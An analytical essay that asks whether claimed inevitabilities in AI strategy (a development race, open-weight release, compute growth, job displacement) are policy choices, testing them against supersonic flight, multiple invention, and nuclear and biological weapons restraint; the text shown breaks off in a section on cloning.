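# Which supposed inevitabilities in AI strategy are actually policy choices

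## What is being called inevitable, and how can the claim be tested?

An inevitability claim about artificial intelligence (AI) is a statement that some development will happen whatever governments, firms or the public decide. Such claims belong to an older tradition called technological determinism, the view that human choices barely affect the course of technology. Four of them recur in arguments over AI strategy: that companies and countries must race to build stronger systems, that someone will openly release powerful models whatever anyone else does, that the computing power behind AI will keep growing, and that AI will displace workers. These claims tend to close discussion, because people who accept them need only ask how to adapt to a development, not whether a tax or a statute is helping to bring it about.

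Frontier companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models of the day. A model consists mostly of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the company's computers adjust during training. An open-weight model has trained weights that anyone can download, run and modify, but frontier companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access to their models. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model, which in practice means specialised chips in data centres.

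The racing claim is the one stated most plainly. On 15 September 2026, just after the heads of several frontier companies had called for a slower pace, Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said that any moratorium on developing AI would hand the country's lead to China (Reuters, cited in Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026). A month later, a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney made the claim in its title, *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026). The commentary's claim is much stronger than Johnson's because it covers both countries, while his is about one country stopping alone.

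The claim that open release is inevitable mostly appears as a premise. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argued on 24 September that the United States should build safer open-weight models or else cede the global ecosystem to China. The argument depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish strong models whatever Washington does. They have so far. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. A released model therefore can't be recalled, but this doesn't show that anyone has to publish the next one.

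Plans often assume the compute claim, but few people state it outright. The closest statement is a remark in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), which infers from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and adds that OpenAI trained the model in 2022. If this is right, the supply of chips roughly determines when a model is trained. The question at issue, however, is what determines the supply of chips.

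*AI-Driven Replacement Of Workers Will Be ‘Fairly Significant’* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Raphael Bostic, former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, told a conference on 12 October 2026 that AI did not yet seem to be replacing workers widely but was on track to displace a substantial number over time. Barnett and colleagues, of the company Mechanize, go further and call full automation inevitable. Senator Bernie Sanders said in October 2025 that AI could displace perhaps 100 million jobs in ten years, but according to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), he also said that measures such as a 32-hour week at full pay could avert the worst. Such forecasts are not very stable. *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026) describes how Microsoft's AI chief in June 2026 became the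 latest industry leader to walk back comments about AI automating white-collar work.

Eisikovits (2024), in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, points out that companies working on AI have an obvious interest in people seeing it as inevitable. They could still be right, so their motive does not settle any of the claims below. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) urges journalists and lawmakers to reject the whole idea of inevitability, but the four claims depend on different things, and one could be true while another is false.

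### Four meanings of "inevitable"

Some of the disagreement is about the word.

A development can be inevitable because it follows from physics or mathematics. For example, the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, wrote in *Variables Affecting a Supersonic Transport Market* (1980) that supersonic aircraft would inevitably use more fuel per seat-mile (one seat carried one mile) than subsonic ones. A subsidy can pay for the extra fuel, but it can't eliminate the difference in fuel use.

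People also call a development inevitable when it is profitable under present rules. An employer deciding whether to replace staff with software weighs wages, payroll taxes and the cost of dismissing people against the price of the software, and legislatures set several of those terms. The claim of inevitability is often right in the short run, while the rules stay the same.

"Inevitable" can mean, too, that a move is the best one for each actor whatever the others do. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between racing and holding back. The scores here are invented, with A's first and higher numbers better:

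| | B holds back | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning it is better whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Neither company can fix this alone. If a regulator fines any company that races 2 points, racing gives A 2 when B holds back and 0 when B races. Holding back still gives A 3 and 1, so it is now better in both cases. Racing was dominant under the original payoffs, but a regulator with power over both companies can change those payoffs. No such regulator exists between two countries, so they would have to agree on the penalty themselves.

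Whether AI companies or countries face scores like these is an empirical question. They can also be wrong about their rivals. The essay in Technology and Society cites Albert Einstein's August 1939 letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs. The United States later built one to beat Germany to it, but it turned out that Germany had never mounted a sustained effort.

Finally, people call a thing inevitable when it is politically hard to change, often because of lock-in, a state in which past investment makes an earlier choice costly to reverse. Cars are the standard example. Once a country has built its roads, suburbs and shopping centres around them, switching to a different transport system means abandoning much of what it built, so the dominance of the car looks inevitable. Eisikovits argues that it looks that way only in hindsight, and contrasts it with smartphones in schools,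 which seemed permanent for about fifteen years until school districts across the United States started to ban them.

### The test and the verdicts

Each claim in turn has to face the same five questions.

1. Who will do what, and by when, according to the claim? "AI will displace workers" cannot fail, because it has no number and no date. Sanders's 100 million jobs in ten years can.
2. Which institutions does that depend on? An institution here is a law, tax, subsidy, contract form, market rule or public body that shapes what people and firms find worth doing.
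3. Did things go differently where those institutions differed, and by how much? This is the hardest evidence to get and the most useful. A country that banned something and saw the same result as its neighbours is evidence for inevitability.
4. Who would have to act, and what would leak away? Leakage is the part of a restricted activity that moves to places or actors the restriction does not reach. If all of it moves, the restriction has changed the address and little else.
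5. Is the option still open, or has lock-in closed it?

The answers lead to one of four verdicts. A claim is *fixed* if no change of rules would alter the outcome. It is *delay only* if rules can change when the outcome happens, but not whether it does. It is a *joint choice* if no single actor can change the outcome but several acting together can, and a *single-actor choice* if one government or firm can change it alone. If "inevitable" means physically necessary, the claim is fixed. Under the other three meanings, it could in principle get any of the four verdicts, depending on who can change the rules and how much activity escapes them.

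A verdict also depends on who is choosing. In the table above, holding back is a joint choice for the two companies but a single-actor choice for a government with authority over both.

Something can be a policy choice in this sense even if choosing differently would be expensive, difficult or unwise. For example, a parliament could outlaw private cars next year, so keeping them legal is a choice, even though a ban would be enormously expensive and hardly anyone supports one.

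### Supersonic passenger flight

In the 1960s the US government set out to build a supersonic airliner, and officials talked about it much as people now talk about AI. Britain and France had agreed to build the Concorde together. Najeeb Halaby, who ran the Federal Aviation Agency, warned President Kennedy that the United States would lose its lead in civil aviation and more than 50,000 jobs if the Concorde succeeded. In June 1963 Pan American Airlines took options on six Concordes, and within days Kennedy told the country to be ready to pay for an American rival.

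The forecast that followed does unusually well on the first question because it gave names, dates and numbers. President Johnson approved prototypes in April 1967, with Boeing to build the airframe and General Electric the engine. Writing at the renamed Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) soon afterwards, Powers and Power expected in *The Supersonic Transport* that the first prototype would fly before the end of 1970 and that, if all went well, the production model could be ready for airline service before the end of 1974. It would carry 300 passengers at 1,786 miles per hour. They put the potential market at up to 1,200 aircraft. The government would spend about $1.2 billion, recover it by the 300th delivery, and collect royalties for 15 years.

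Public funding and noise law were the two institutions that mattered most, because the plan had the government paying much of the development cost, and an aircraft flying faster than sound drags a shock wave that people below hear as a boom.

Congress cut funding for the American supersonic airliner in 1971, and it never flew. Britain and France kept funding theirs, which allows a comparison. Their aircraft entered service in 1976, although Powers and Power had forecast that it would do so before 1970, and production stopped at 16. The difference in institutions therefore accounted for 16 aircraft, against a forecast in the hundreds.

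The ban came two years after the vote, so it cannot have ended the American programme, but the dislike of sonic booms that led to it predated the vote. In 1964 the government flew 1,253 supersonic test flights over Oklahoma City, at eight booms a day, to see how residents would react. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) attributes the ban to public backlash against tests of this kind in the 1960s and 1970s. The 1973 rule prohibited civil flight above Mach 1 (the speed of sound) in the United States without special authorisation. The agency said at the time that it did not object to speed itself, but researchers could not tell it what level of boom was acceptable, so it allowed none.

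The failure was probably mostly economic. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that by 1970 a supersonic airliner would cost 3.6 to 4 times as much to build as an equivalent subsonic one. It could make about twice as many trips, which brought total operating costs down to 1.35 to 1.45 times the subsonic figure, but fares would still have had to rise to match. It would also burn perhaps 1.5 to 2 times as much fuel per seat-mile. A larger, slower plane could also move more people. The office's table lists the Concorde with 90 seats at 1,300 miles per hour, or 117,000 seat-miles an hour. The Boeing 747, six years older, had 405 seats at 575 miles per hour, or 232,875 seat-miles an hour.

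The ocean routes are the best evidence, because the ban did not apply to them as long as no boom reached the US coast. In its next chapter, *Prospects for Future Long-Range Aircraft*, the office estimated that even with American boom restrictions, the world fleet had room for as many as 300 to 500 more advanced supersonic aircraft. The 1967 plan broke even at 300 deliveries, but no manufacturer built these aircraft.

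The law still had some effect. The Mercatus Center, at George Mason University, argues that the ban shrank the potential market and created uncertainty for companies without federal contracts. The Office of Technology Assessment's arithmetic helps explain how a smaller market would hurt, because aircraft get cheaper as a factory builds more of them. In the office's example, better technology cuts a supersonic fare by 10 percent, the market grows from 100 aircraft to about 175, and the longer production run brings the total fare cut to 17 percent. Losing the overland routes has the opposite effect, with a smaller market, a shorter production run and higher fares. The ban therefore made poor economics worse, though none of these estimates isolates by how much. The office was uncertain whether the aircraft would have succeeded, and its fare model is fairly favourable to the project. In that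 model, at incomes projected for 1995, about 80 percent of travellers on the New York–Paris route would pay 25 percent more to fly supersonic, and about 35 percent would pay 75 percent more.

Halaby had feared that the supersonic industry would move to Europe, but very little of it did. The industry there amounted to 16 Concordes. The ban was hard to escape because a boom lands under the flight path, so a foreign airline gains nothing by registering its aircraft elsewhere. In 1978 the FAA extended the rule to aircraft that were still outside the country but whose booms reached American soil.

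The US government is now moving to lift its ban on supersonic flight over land. On 6 June 2025 President Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Leading the World in Supersonic Flight* (2025), that blamed more than fifty years of outdated regulation for the absence of such flights and gave the FAA 180 days to repeal the ban. The agency published a proposal about seven months after that deadline. It would replace the speed limit with a noise limit: no boom above 0.11 pounds per square foot at the surface, less than a tenth of the pressure from the Oklahoma City test flights. Pilots can meet the limit by choosing a height and speed at which the atmosphere bends the boom back upwards before it reaches the ground, as the company Boom Supersonic did in a test in February 2025. Noise rules for take-off and landing are still to come, with a deadline of June 2027, and Congress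 is considering its own bill, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*.

The 1967 forecast counts as a case of single-actor choice, because Congress stopped the American airliner by declining to pay for it. The broader expectation, that supersonic travel would become an ordinary way to cross an ocean, failed on routes where no law prevented it. Boom Supersonic or a successor may yet prove the forecasters right, which would make the episode delay only, but without a date that claim can't be proved false. Supersonic flight is also an easy case for anyone who doubts inevitability. Subsonic jets did nearly the same job for less money, so the United States lost rather little by giving up the faster aircraft.

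## Is the course of technology fixed in advance?

People who think the future of technology is fixed can accept the fate of the American supersonic airliner fairly easily, because it had a good substitute. Barnett and colleagues allow for such cases in their October 2025 essay, probably the most forceful recent argument for inevitability. They argue that the future course of civilisation is, to a first approximation, already set, that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses now, and that barriers will only delay the result. Their company, Mechanize, is in the business of automating work, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to join it.

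### The argument from Mechanize

The argument starts from the fact that technologies depend on one another. For example, nobody could build a telescope before someone learned to grind lenses. Players of strategy games call a map of such prerequisites a tech tree, and Barnett and colleagues claim that people discover this tree rather than design it.

Part of their evidence is simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart, reportedly in March and April 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone. Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the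 thirty-ninth.

They also point to societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been developing separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated fields, street grids, the number zero, currency, tax officials and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, much as vertebrates and octopuses separately evolved similar eyes.

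Governments have blocked some technologies, but Barnett and colleagues argue that this is easy only where a good substitute exists. Countries could turn away from nuclear power because coal, gas and dams also produce energy, but nothing else does what nuclear weapons do, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. The rule Barnett and colleagues propose is that attempts to forgo a technology fail when it offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages. They say human cloning fits this rule because any advantage from it would take decades or longer to appear. By this reasoning, AI looks like the extreme case of a technology with no substitute because it could in principle perform any task, and a country that refused it would soon fall behind.

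### How often do people invent the same thing?

The sociologist Robert Merton (1963) noted that historians, lawyers, engineers, Marxists and anti-Marxists had been pointing out for a century and a half that several people often make the same discovery. He hypothesized that all scientific discoveries are in principle "multiples", made by more than one person, and that discoveries made by only one person are the exceptions that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a University of Turku page on Merton, gives the example of Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death, and other scientists rediscovered them.

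A list of famous cases can't show how common independent discovery is, because nobody lists the discoveries that only one person made. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that tried to count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2 percent said that somebody had already beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, about 2.5 percent of projects are beaten before they are finished. A study of structural biology from 1999 to 2017 found multiple teams behind 2.9 percent of proteins. The figure is far lower for American patents, where officials decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first, against some 6.3 million successful applications, or about 0.02 percent.

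These rates allow a rough estimate of the chance that an idea stays unpublished after its inventor gives up. Suppose the idea takes a year to work out, and each year there is a 3 percent chance that somebody else publishes it. The chance that nobody has published it after twenty years is 0.97²⁰, or about 54 percent. At 2 percent a year, it is 67 percent.

That is far from inevitability, but the calculation gives every idea the same chance, and New Things Under the Sun concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas people know will be big. Everyone in the field knows that AI is big, so the low averages are weak evidence about it. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, reach a conclusion closer to Merton's, using more than 40 million journal articles. They counted papers as multiples of one another if they independently displaced the same earlier work. By this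 measure, breakthroughs usually come in groups. The standard is looser than the others, since two papers can make the same predecessor obsolete without containing the same idea. Li, Lin and Wu also found that a few discoveries have very many co-discoverers. This is consistent with researchers crowding towards the problems they all think important, but not with Merton's assumption that repeats are independent chance events.

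I suspect the larger weakness is in what rival inventors share.

 

Hall and Héroult had presumably read much the same chemistry, and Bell and Gray filed at the same patent office. Their cases show that people with the same knowledge and rewards tend to take the same next step. Finding out whether the knowledge and rewards could have been different requires comparing groups that were cut off from each other.

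War has sometimes split scientists into isolated communities. During the First World War, the share of citations that scientists gave to papers from the enemy side fell by 85 percent, and the topics of the two sides' papers drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians built up whole subfields that Americans barely touched. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on a problem for twenty years, and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer, before he learned that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. But the output and citations of mathematics changed little once the two traditions met. Isolated communities can work on different things for decades, but it is hard to say whether either side missed anything essential.

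Prerequisites also set only the earliest date for an invention. A writer in the magazine Asterisk has charted more than 1,550 technologies and the links between them, which form something like a tree. But the first known hourglass appears in an Italian painting of 1338, about 1,300 years after the invention of glass-blowing and a few decades after Europe had mechanical clocks. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg mentions the mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage conceived in the 1820s and engineers mostly completed by 1991. The workshops of the 1820s could probably have built it.

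Expensive computing probably delayed AI. Allan Dafoe, who wrote a doctoral thesis on technological determinism and later joined Google DeepMind, told 80,000 Hours in February 2025 that the main ideas for training neural networks came long before they had much effect, because computing cost too much. Once computing was cheap, any doctoral student could experiment, so somebody would have made the breakthrough before long. This is a good argument that the breakthrough would have come within a window of years, but not that it would have come in a particular year.

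### Competition as the selecting force

*Technocalvinism* (Drago, 2025) disputes the evidence from isolated societies. The Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport. The usual explanation is that they had no animals to pull carts. Drago answers that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo on the animals' backs. Technologies can also disappear. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Drago also has a stake in the argument, because he co-founded a start-up, Workshop Labs, and wants engineers to build AI that assists workers.

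Mexico had no carts until the Spanish brought them. This does little to weaken Barnett and colleagues' loose claim that societies develop roughly the same things. It counts more against their statement that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place.

Dafoe's theory explains how groups can converge on a technology without anyone wanting the overall result. Dafoe says that technology opens a door and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Any group can ignore a new technology at first. But if one group uses it to gain an advantage, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group.

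Dafoe's main example is Japan, whose choice to restrict gunmaking lasted as long as stronger countries left it alone. The Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for 200 to 250 years, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns. Some historians doubt that the Japanese forgot the craft, but the argument depends only on the country having fallen far behind. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that moved upwind without sails, demonstrated their cannon, and promised to come back with more. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, and Japan then set out to learn everything it could from the West.

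Japan sustained a supposedly impossible choice for two centuries. However, it is an island, and Dafoe's interviewer pointed out that a country on the Asian steppe would have felt the pressure much sooner. Companies that sell AI to the same customers have no similar protection from each other, so they would probably feel the pressure quickly.

Dafoe acknowledges that the theory works better at some scales than others. Historians who study the making of a bicycle up close find competing visions and dead ends, while scholars who look at centuries find trends that nobody seems to control. Dafoe compares this to wind making ripples on water while the moon moves the tide. The theory is a better guide to whether a large country can go without electricity for a century than to what its legislature will do next year. It also depends on how strong the competition is, and Dafoe thinks military competition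 has declined a lot in the modern era. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, argue that countries adopt new technology to avoid vulnerability to attack or coercion, and that competition among states affects how willing leaders are to enact policies that speed adoption. On their account, competitive pressure varies over time and acts through governments' own policies.

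If competition makes a technology inevitable, then it is inevitable only while the rivals have no authority above them, like the two companies in the earlier table before a regulator fined them for racing. Some critics of the Mechanize essay add that humanity coordinates badly now but could get better at it, and could then choose among technologies. Barnett and colleagues would struggle to deny this, because their own list of things that isolated societies converge on includes monarchies, bureaucracies and armies, which all get large numbers of people to act together. If societies reliably invent those under pressure, they might also invent ways to monitor and enforce a limit on AI. But they might not do so in time, because international institutions can take generations to mature and AI companies release new models every few months.

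### Can anything count against the thesis?

Drago also charges that nothing could refute the thesis. If a society gives up a technology, determinists can say it wasn't decisive, and if a technology arrives centuries late, they can say it still arrived. The Mechanize essay's treatment of cloning comes close to this. But the charge is a little too strong, because Barnett and colleagues state a rule that could be tested by listing in advance which technologies offer quick, overwhelming advantages, then watching whether governments hold them back. The rule becomes untestable only if the sole evidence of a technology's decisive advantage is that nobody managed to hold it back.

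Merton's hypothesis has a similar problem. A discovery that only one person made still counts as a potential multiple, so no discovery can be evidence against the hypothesis. According to *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014), Merton called it "apparently incorrigible".

Matthijs Maas's *No True Scotland* describes another way to defend the idea that technology follows a fixed course, which is to dismiss societies that don't fit as not properly technological. If a civilisation is defined as a society with monuments, roads and a standing army, then all civilisations converged on them by definition. Maas examines five ways of deciding which societies count and finds none satisfactory. The most plausible is to weigh societies by how much they contributed to the industrial revolution, but scholars disagree over whether coal, population, printing or culture mattered most,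 and each answer gives a different set of societies. Maas also cites the economic historian Robert Heilbroner, who thought technical change followed a more predictable path under capitalism than in ancient China or Rome. If Heilbroner was right, modern cases are better evidence about AI than Aztec ones, but the predictability would then depend on markets, whose rules are written by legislatures.

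The substitutes rule also takes the supply of substitutes as given. Drago's counterexample is renewable energy, which couldn't compete with fossil fuels until governments and investors paid to develop it. People who want to restrain a technology can therefore start by paying for an alternative. Sandberg, who surveyed past bans, found that demand is only one factor. Bans can work when the equipment is large, expensive and visible, or when a single body decides and enforces. They tend to fail when small groups can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight. Training a frontier model takes highly visible data centres, which favours control, but many people want the result and no single body decides. Sandberg's conditions therefore give a mixed answer on whether restraint would work, whereas the substitutes rule predicts that it will fail.

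### From invention to deployment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls his more careful version of the thesis the technological completion conjecture. The conjecture is that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. It doesn't specify which devices will provide those capabilities, or when. Sandberg illustrates it with helicopters, which came a few centuries after Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew. Sandberg also reads it as a claim about what an advanced civilisation could do if it needed or wanted to, though it may take only one person or a small group to want it.

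Even if the conjecture is true, it doesn't follow that a particular company will deploy software that replaces office workers within ten years, under the tax and employment law of 2026. For that, the invention has to come soon, the company has to have it, customers have to buy it, and the law has to allow it and stay as it is. The history of aluminium smelting has almost no bearing on most of these conditions. Barnett and colleagues concede that it may be possible to delay a technology or regulate its use, which is most of what governments do about technology.

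Drago remarks of the recruiting pitch that people who truly believe their cause is inevitable have no need to work for it. That is slightly unfair, because someone can be sure of an outcome and still want it sooner. But Barnett and colleagues say that the real choice is whether to hasten automation or wait for others to start it, and if hiring engineers hastens it, then its timing depends on what people do. Drago argues that people's choices have already brought general AI decades closer. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when keeping it private would have been more profitable, and donors gave OpenAI a billion dollars without expecting a return. Given Dafoe's point about cheap computing, a few years seems more plausible than decades.

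The argument for inevitability is partly right. Inventions have prerequisites, which rules out many of the orders in which they could appear. When many capable groups are pursuing an idea they all know is important, one group's withdrawal probably won't prevent it and may not delay it much. If a rival can quickly turn a technology into power, a country or company that gives it up alone puts itself at a disadvantage and may later reverse its decision. A company or country acting alone can therefore often only delay a widely wanted capability, not prevent it.

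The value of a delay depends on what happens during it. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous capability will arrive in four years and that a defence against it will take six years to develop, starting now. People would be undefended for two years. If the capability were delayed by three years, it would arrive a year after the defence was ready. But if researchers can't start on the defence until the capability exists for them to study, the delay postpones both, and people are undefended for six years either way.

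Sandberg's historical example is vaccines, which had no strong reason to come after long sea voyages and would have prevented massive pandemics in the New World if they had come first. An early technology can also attract investment, set standards and shape regulations that constrain later ones, so the order of arrival can matter long after they have all arrived. Barnett and colleagues, however, worry that delay postpones medical cures, and the more useful the technology is, the more harm the delay does.

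Dafoe supports developing protective technologies first, and gives the seat belt as something engineers could have invented before the car, but doubts that people can often do this. They would have to identify two workable paths and foresee where each leads, and anyone who could reliably spot even the next workable step could build a great business on it. Simply delaying the dangerous work takes less foresight. Supporters of a delay need to know only that the defensive work will continue in the meantime, but they can't assume this when the same few companies do both.

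## Which technologies have governments stopped or held back?

The American supersonic airliner is one of many technologies that people delayed, dropped or never built. Matthijs Maas began collecting such cases at Cambridge and described them in *Paths Untaken* (2022), published on the legal blog Verfassungsblog. Posting online as MMMaas, Maas put the collection at about 160 candidates, many of which still needed proper analysis. Each has a subjective score for how strong the restraint was and how well it would carry over to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what people can.

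Several of the delays had little to do with governments. People had been weaving for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Neural networks may have been delayed by decades because early money and hardware went to a rival approach, symbolic AI. Other projects had a plan or a prototype before they were cancelled. These include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet computer network called OGAS, and a programme to develop "machines that think", which the Pentagon's research agency ended in the early 1990s.

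Maas thinks people underestimate how often this happens. They remember new weapons and broken arms treaties better than cancelled projects, and they tend to assume that a cancelled project would never have worked. That assumption is sometimes right. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but the cars' batteries were also heavy and gave a short range. Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, had no obvious military purpose that smaller bombs couldn't serve.

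Jeffrey Heninger, of the research group AI Impacts, used a stricter definition. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* defines a "resisted technological temptation" as a case where somebody had a large incentive to pursue a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Heninger investigated nuclear power, geoengineering (cooling the planet, for example by reflecting sunlight) and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Geoengineering might be worth $1–10 trillion a year for a cost of $1–10 billion, yet opposition from scientists and activists has stopped even small experiments.

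*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa's summary of the three for AI Impacts, raises the main doubt about them. A Covid vaccine one month sooner would have saved many thousands of lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more from it. If nobody could capture a technology's benefits, forgoing it took little restraint.

### Nuclear weapons

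The atomic bomb has spread more slowly than forecasters expected, though few technologies offer a government more. While running for president in 1960, John F. Kennedy cited indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). Only China joined in that time. In 1963 Kennedy spoke of 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975 (HistoryCentral, *Press Conference March 21, 1963*). There were six in 1970, counting Israel, which has never acknowledged its weapons. After India's test in 1974, the CIA judged that ten more nations had the potential and the incentive to build nuclear weapons, but according to the history site Bunk, only Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa did. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) counts nine nuclear-armed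 states today.

Kennedy's 1963 forecast of how many countries would have nuclear weapons came with the condition "unless we are successful", because he was defending talks on a test ban. The low number of nuclear-armed countries is therefore consistent with the policy having worked, and doesn't prove him wrong.

Many governments explored or pursued nuclear weapons and then stopped. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme, 17 that launched one and ten that acquired weapons. South Africa, one of the ten, dismantled its six warheads in 1989. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up Soviet weapons left on their soil. South Korea and Taiwan faced dangerous neighbours but reversed their programmes under what *Nuclear U-Turns* (Hersman and Peters) describes as tremendous American pressure.

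The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, usually gets the credit for limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and open their nuclear facilities to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Sceptics argue that the treaty has little effect because countries that join don't want the bomb anyway. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, weighs both views and concludes that the treaty probably did restrain countries, chiefly because inspections made weapons programmes harder to hide.

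Some statistical evidence also suggests that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that six of 13 quantitative studies linked the treaty to less proliferation, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant link. The most careful study, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, compared countries that had joined with countries that looked equally likely to join but hadn't. The estimated chance of pursuing a weapon in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it. If those rates held for twenty years, the chance of pursuing one at some point would be about 75 percent outside (1 − 0.9335²⁰) and 20 percent inside. But governments hide their nuclear ambitions, so the comparison can't fully separate the treaty's effect from members'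 existing lack of interest in nuclear weapons.

Inspections have also failed. In 1991 coalition forces in Iraq found a complete weapon design and roughly 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. The agency then widened its inspections to look for undeclared sites, yet it largely missed a Syrian facility that Israel bombed in 2007. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a weapon three years later. In November 2026 Iranian MPs were debating whether to leave as well, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

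The first and most ambitious attempt was the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, which the Soviet Union rejected. American disarmament was to come only after controls were in place, so the Soviets would have given up their programme while the United States still had bombs. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons writers on AI have drawn from the episode, including a warning that rivals won't see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's lead.

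Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and no treaty has disarmed any of the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers. The number of other countries that have them seems to be a joint choice by governments, and it depended heavily on the United States being willing to press its own allies not to build them.

### Biological weapons

By the late 1960s the United States had worked on germ weapons for about 25 years and held stocks of several. Some American scientists worried that such weapons would give poor countries a substitute for the atomic bomb. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued that the country with the largest nuclear arsenal had nothing to gain by showing others how to kill people cheaply. On 25 November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited the programme to defensive research. The army destroyed its stocks over the next few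 years.

Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States sponsored the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no inspectors.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme. From the early 1970s Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian drug business, employed tens of thousands of people on weapons and related work. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the authorities blamed contaminated meat. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme only in 1992. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, later wrote that his colleagues had never believed Nixon had ended the American programme. The convention had no inspections, so neither side could show the other that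 it had stopped.

Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention is difficult to check even with inspectors, because the same fermenters can produce vaccines or weapons. Governments negotiated an inspection system for years, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly on the grounds that it would expose company secrets without catching violators.

Nixon could end the US biological weapons programme on his own, and the country gave up little because it had nuclear weapons. Other countries agreed to restraint jointly, by treaty, but the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three sponsors, violated it for about twenty years. No government openly runs a biological weapons programme today, and a state that has to hide its weapons can't easily train an army to use them or threaten anyone with them.

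### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult sheep's cell. Many commentators expected a human clone within a few years. The following winter Richard Seed, an American physicist, announced that he would open a clinic to clone people. In December 2002 a company called Clonaid claimed the birth of a cloned girl but never produced evidence. Nearly thirty years after Dolly, no birth of a human clone has been confirmed.

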